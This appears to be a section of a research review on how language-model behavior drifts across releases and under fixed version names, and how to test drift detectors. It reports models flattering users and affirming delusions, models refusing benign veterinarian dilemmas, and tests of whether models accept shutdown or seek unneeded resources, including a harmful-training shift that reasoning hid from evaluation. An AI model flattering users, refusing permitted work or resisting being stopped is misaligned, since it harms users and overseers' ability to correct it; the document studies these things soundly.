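### Moral values and character across releases

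*Tracing Moral Value Drift across Large Language Model Generations* (Naser, 2026) tracks changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan points out that neither Naser nor Chen and colleagues report the smallest change their studies could have detected.

Answering habits are easy to mistake for moral judgments, and they also change between releases. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias toward answering "no" of 0.91 out of a possible 1. That bias was 0.27 in Sonnet 4.6 and indistinguishable from zero in Sonnet 5. A tester who asked each release only whether it approved of an action would have seen approval rise from one version to the next, even if the models' moral views had stayed the same.

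In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that most users would call character. They had another model, Kimi K2, play a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories and talk to ChatGPT models for 20 turns. Graders scored each reply for four helpful behaviors, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

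Researchers tested the model named gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August runs by SpiralBench, the project that designed the test. Both sets of runs used the same 14 scenarios, with GPT-5 as the judge. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the reversal is very large. The results for ChatGPT-4o, tested in the same way on the same two dates, hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the simulated user or the judge caused the reversal. The name ends in "latest", which means the provider can point it at a newer version at any time.

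### Drift under a fixed version name

According to Anthropic's documentation, as Huang quotes it, the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model name. But Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in August 2026 than in June under the same name.

Huang sent 768 matched trials through the same command-line program in June and August. With reasoning off, the model's tendency to favor an option because of its place in the list fell from 0.176 to 0.091, while its bias toward "no" stayed at 0.273. That drop was measured on only 11 groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found drops of 41 to 48%. In August, the model refused to answer two dilemmas about a veterinarian that it had answered in June. At the low reasoning setting, it reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August.

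If Anthropic kept its promise, the cause lies in the serving settings. These are everything a provider controls around the weights, including the instructions it adds to the input, how it routes requests, how much the model reasons, and the filters that block some requests. Anthropic says in its documentation that changes to these settings can produce minor differences. Changing the weights changes θ in the formula for the next token, while changing the serving settings can alter the text the network receives, how the program draws tokens from the probabilities, or whether the reply reaches the user.

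Huang couldn't identify which setting had changed, but settings can affect behavior a lot. During the same period in August, Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of the 480 rating questions about the veterinarian with reasoning off or set to low, but it refused none when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget.

Not all models drift this way. When Huang sent identical prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 two weeks apart, 98.8% of the answers matched, as did 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 after four weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% of its answers after 3 to 14 days, but its answers vary a lot between runs anyway, and its average position on the dilemmas barely moved.

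In a chat window, users can see even less of what has changed. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. One task was to score the long-term effects of 40 government actions from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day typically differed by 0.3 to 0.6 points per action. For four of the five configurations, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, while most pairs of different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 on the same day. Part of the change over time came from Vasilyev shuffling the order of the actions each day.

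The exceptions were three changes in the services. Mistral's answers shifted when its chat interface changed mid-month, and they didn't shift back. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August instead of January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out. Users would have seen little or no sign of these changes. An agent's owner who tested a persona on one of those days could have mistaken a temporary change for the model's usual behavior.

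A model's behavior can also depend on how it is accessed. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o in the chat window and through the API, the interface that software uses. The harmful behavior was nearly twice as strong through the API, and the chat version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Based on OpenAI's documentation, they assumed that both used the same underlying model. If so, the difference comes from the serving settings, and a persona that a company tests through the API could behave differently in a consumer app.

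Even the same weights don't always get the same score on rented servers. Kaplan ran one unmodified model on several server instances, and the share of acceptable answers varied by up to about 3 percentage points. An owner who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the same machine with the same software can rule out most of these causes. With a hosted model, the owner can only record the date and settings of each test and repeat part of the test later.

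Researchers can also be too quick to blame a silent update. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge to train an agent's preferences between ways of answering. In May, preferences learned on one kind of task strongly affected those on another, with an average effect of 1.18 and values between 0.74 and 1.74. In June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight repetitions, although the model name specified a fixed, dated version. Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. But the May and June requests both went through a reseller of API access, and the effect returned when Liu used a different service on June 27. The eight identical zeros look more like a technical fault than a change in the model's judgment.

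### Testing the drift test

Kaplan proposes that anyone who measures drift should first check the measuring tool. His test covers three dispositions. The self-interest part has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model would turn down money, access or influence that it doesn't need for its task. Another 30 questions ask whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. A separate language model classifies each reply. Kaplan tried the test on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

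As a first check, Kaplan compared each model with itself by asking every question twice in 40 combinations of model, training and settings. The true difference between the rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

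The second check is whether the test detects a known change. Kaplan trained copies of both models, each on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because any extra training can change a model. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A developer who updates a model for a harmless purpose may therefore also change how it handles unrelated requests.

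The third step is to state the smallest detectable change:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

A result normally counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change is 2.8 standard errors, the measured change will pass that limit about 80% of the time. For self-interest, the minimum detectable change was about 3 points on Qwen with reasoning on, but 6.5 to 11 points on Llama and on Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers varied more. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions, so detecting a change of 1 point instead of 3.2 would take about ten times as many, or roughly 300.

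Most of the noise came from the tested models and only 2 to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates the model before and after a change. That holds only if the biases affect both versions equally. A judge that prefers long replies, for example, would favor the new version if it writes more.

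A single score for all the dispositions can hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, fully harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Huang's results for Sonnet 4.6 show the same problem, since one bias halved while another stayed the same.

The approach would suit persona tests well. A tester could create a known difference by weakening the persona specification on the old model, such as by removing a rule or changing "never" to "rarely". If the test doesn't detect that difference, finding no difference after an upgrade is very weak evidence that the persona's behavior stayed the same.

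### A shift that reasoning hid

Kaplan's most important result concerns models that can reason before they answer. The table gives the percentage-point change in Qwen's rate of acceptable self-interest answers, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
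| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, because the 90% confidence interval lay within 3 points of zero. That result would have been correct for reasoning on, but badly misleading about how the model behaved with reasoning off.

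A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and only 5 after 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the shift, but less of it, and the evidence for this effect is weaker. The model didn't appear to be concealing bad intentions, since its written reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers.

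One likely explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back behavior from the developer's original training. With reasoning on, the comparison copy gave acceptable answers about 97% of the time, and differences tend to shrink near the top of a scale, but this can't explain most of a 30-point gap. Developers usually train reasoning and answers together, so their updates may not produce such a large split. Kaplan tested no provider updates, and both of his models were small.

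The finding makes Huang's observation about Sonnet 4.6 more worrying. If a provider changes how often a model reasons at a given setting, the owner's agent may start to answer in untested ways, even though the weights and the persona specification are the same. Testing a persona with reasoning both on and off would at least show how much its behavior depends on that setting.

### How users reacted to updated companions

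Some people notice version changes because they are attached to a chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues on two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

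The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

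This is evidence that people perceived a break in the character, but the researchers didn't measure the chatbots' behavior. The percentages count posts, and upset users may have posted more. As De Freitas acknowledges, people who post on Reddit may not be typical users, and words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, so some users may have been looking for differences. The Replika update removed a feature, which is different from giving a new model the same instructions.

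Other evidence supports the ChatGPT users' impression. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the models through the chat window, they found about three times as much harmful behavior, a category that includes flattery, in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5. Users who missed the old version's warmth may have been reacting to the same change that a researcher would welcome as restraint.

### None of these studies held a persona fixed

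None of the studies in this section held a persona specification constant across versions. Fan and colleagues put a short role instruction in one of their three wordings but averaged its results with those of the other two. Huang's program added a short, constant text that identified the software but did not describe a character. Vasilyev opened a new temporary chat for every run. Kirgis and colleagues did use a persona, but it belonged to the simulated user. Many Replika users had shaped a companion over months, but the research on their posts recorded their feelings about it, not the text that defined it.

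The studies therefore show that a model's default behavior can change between releases or dates, as agents' work habits also do from one GPT-5 release to the next. They don't show how much of that change remains when the model is given a persona. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent without a persona refuses 60% of improper refunds on the old version and 40% on the new one. If a strict persona raises both figures to 80%, it eliminates the difference between versions. If it adds 20 points to each, the strict agent still refuses 20 points less often on the new version, falling from 80% to 60%.

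To check whether a persona has the same effect on a new version of a model, a tester needs to run the old and new versions, each with and without the persona. Kang and colleagues used this design for models from different developers and found that the same files helped one model and not another. It would work equally well for two releases in the same model line, but only while both are available. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, so anyone who wants to compare it with Sonnet 5.5 has to rely on answers they saved before November 30. Those answers are useful only if the tester also kept the exact persona text, the reasoning setting and the date.
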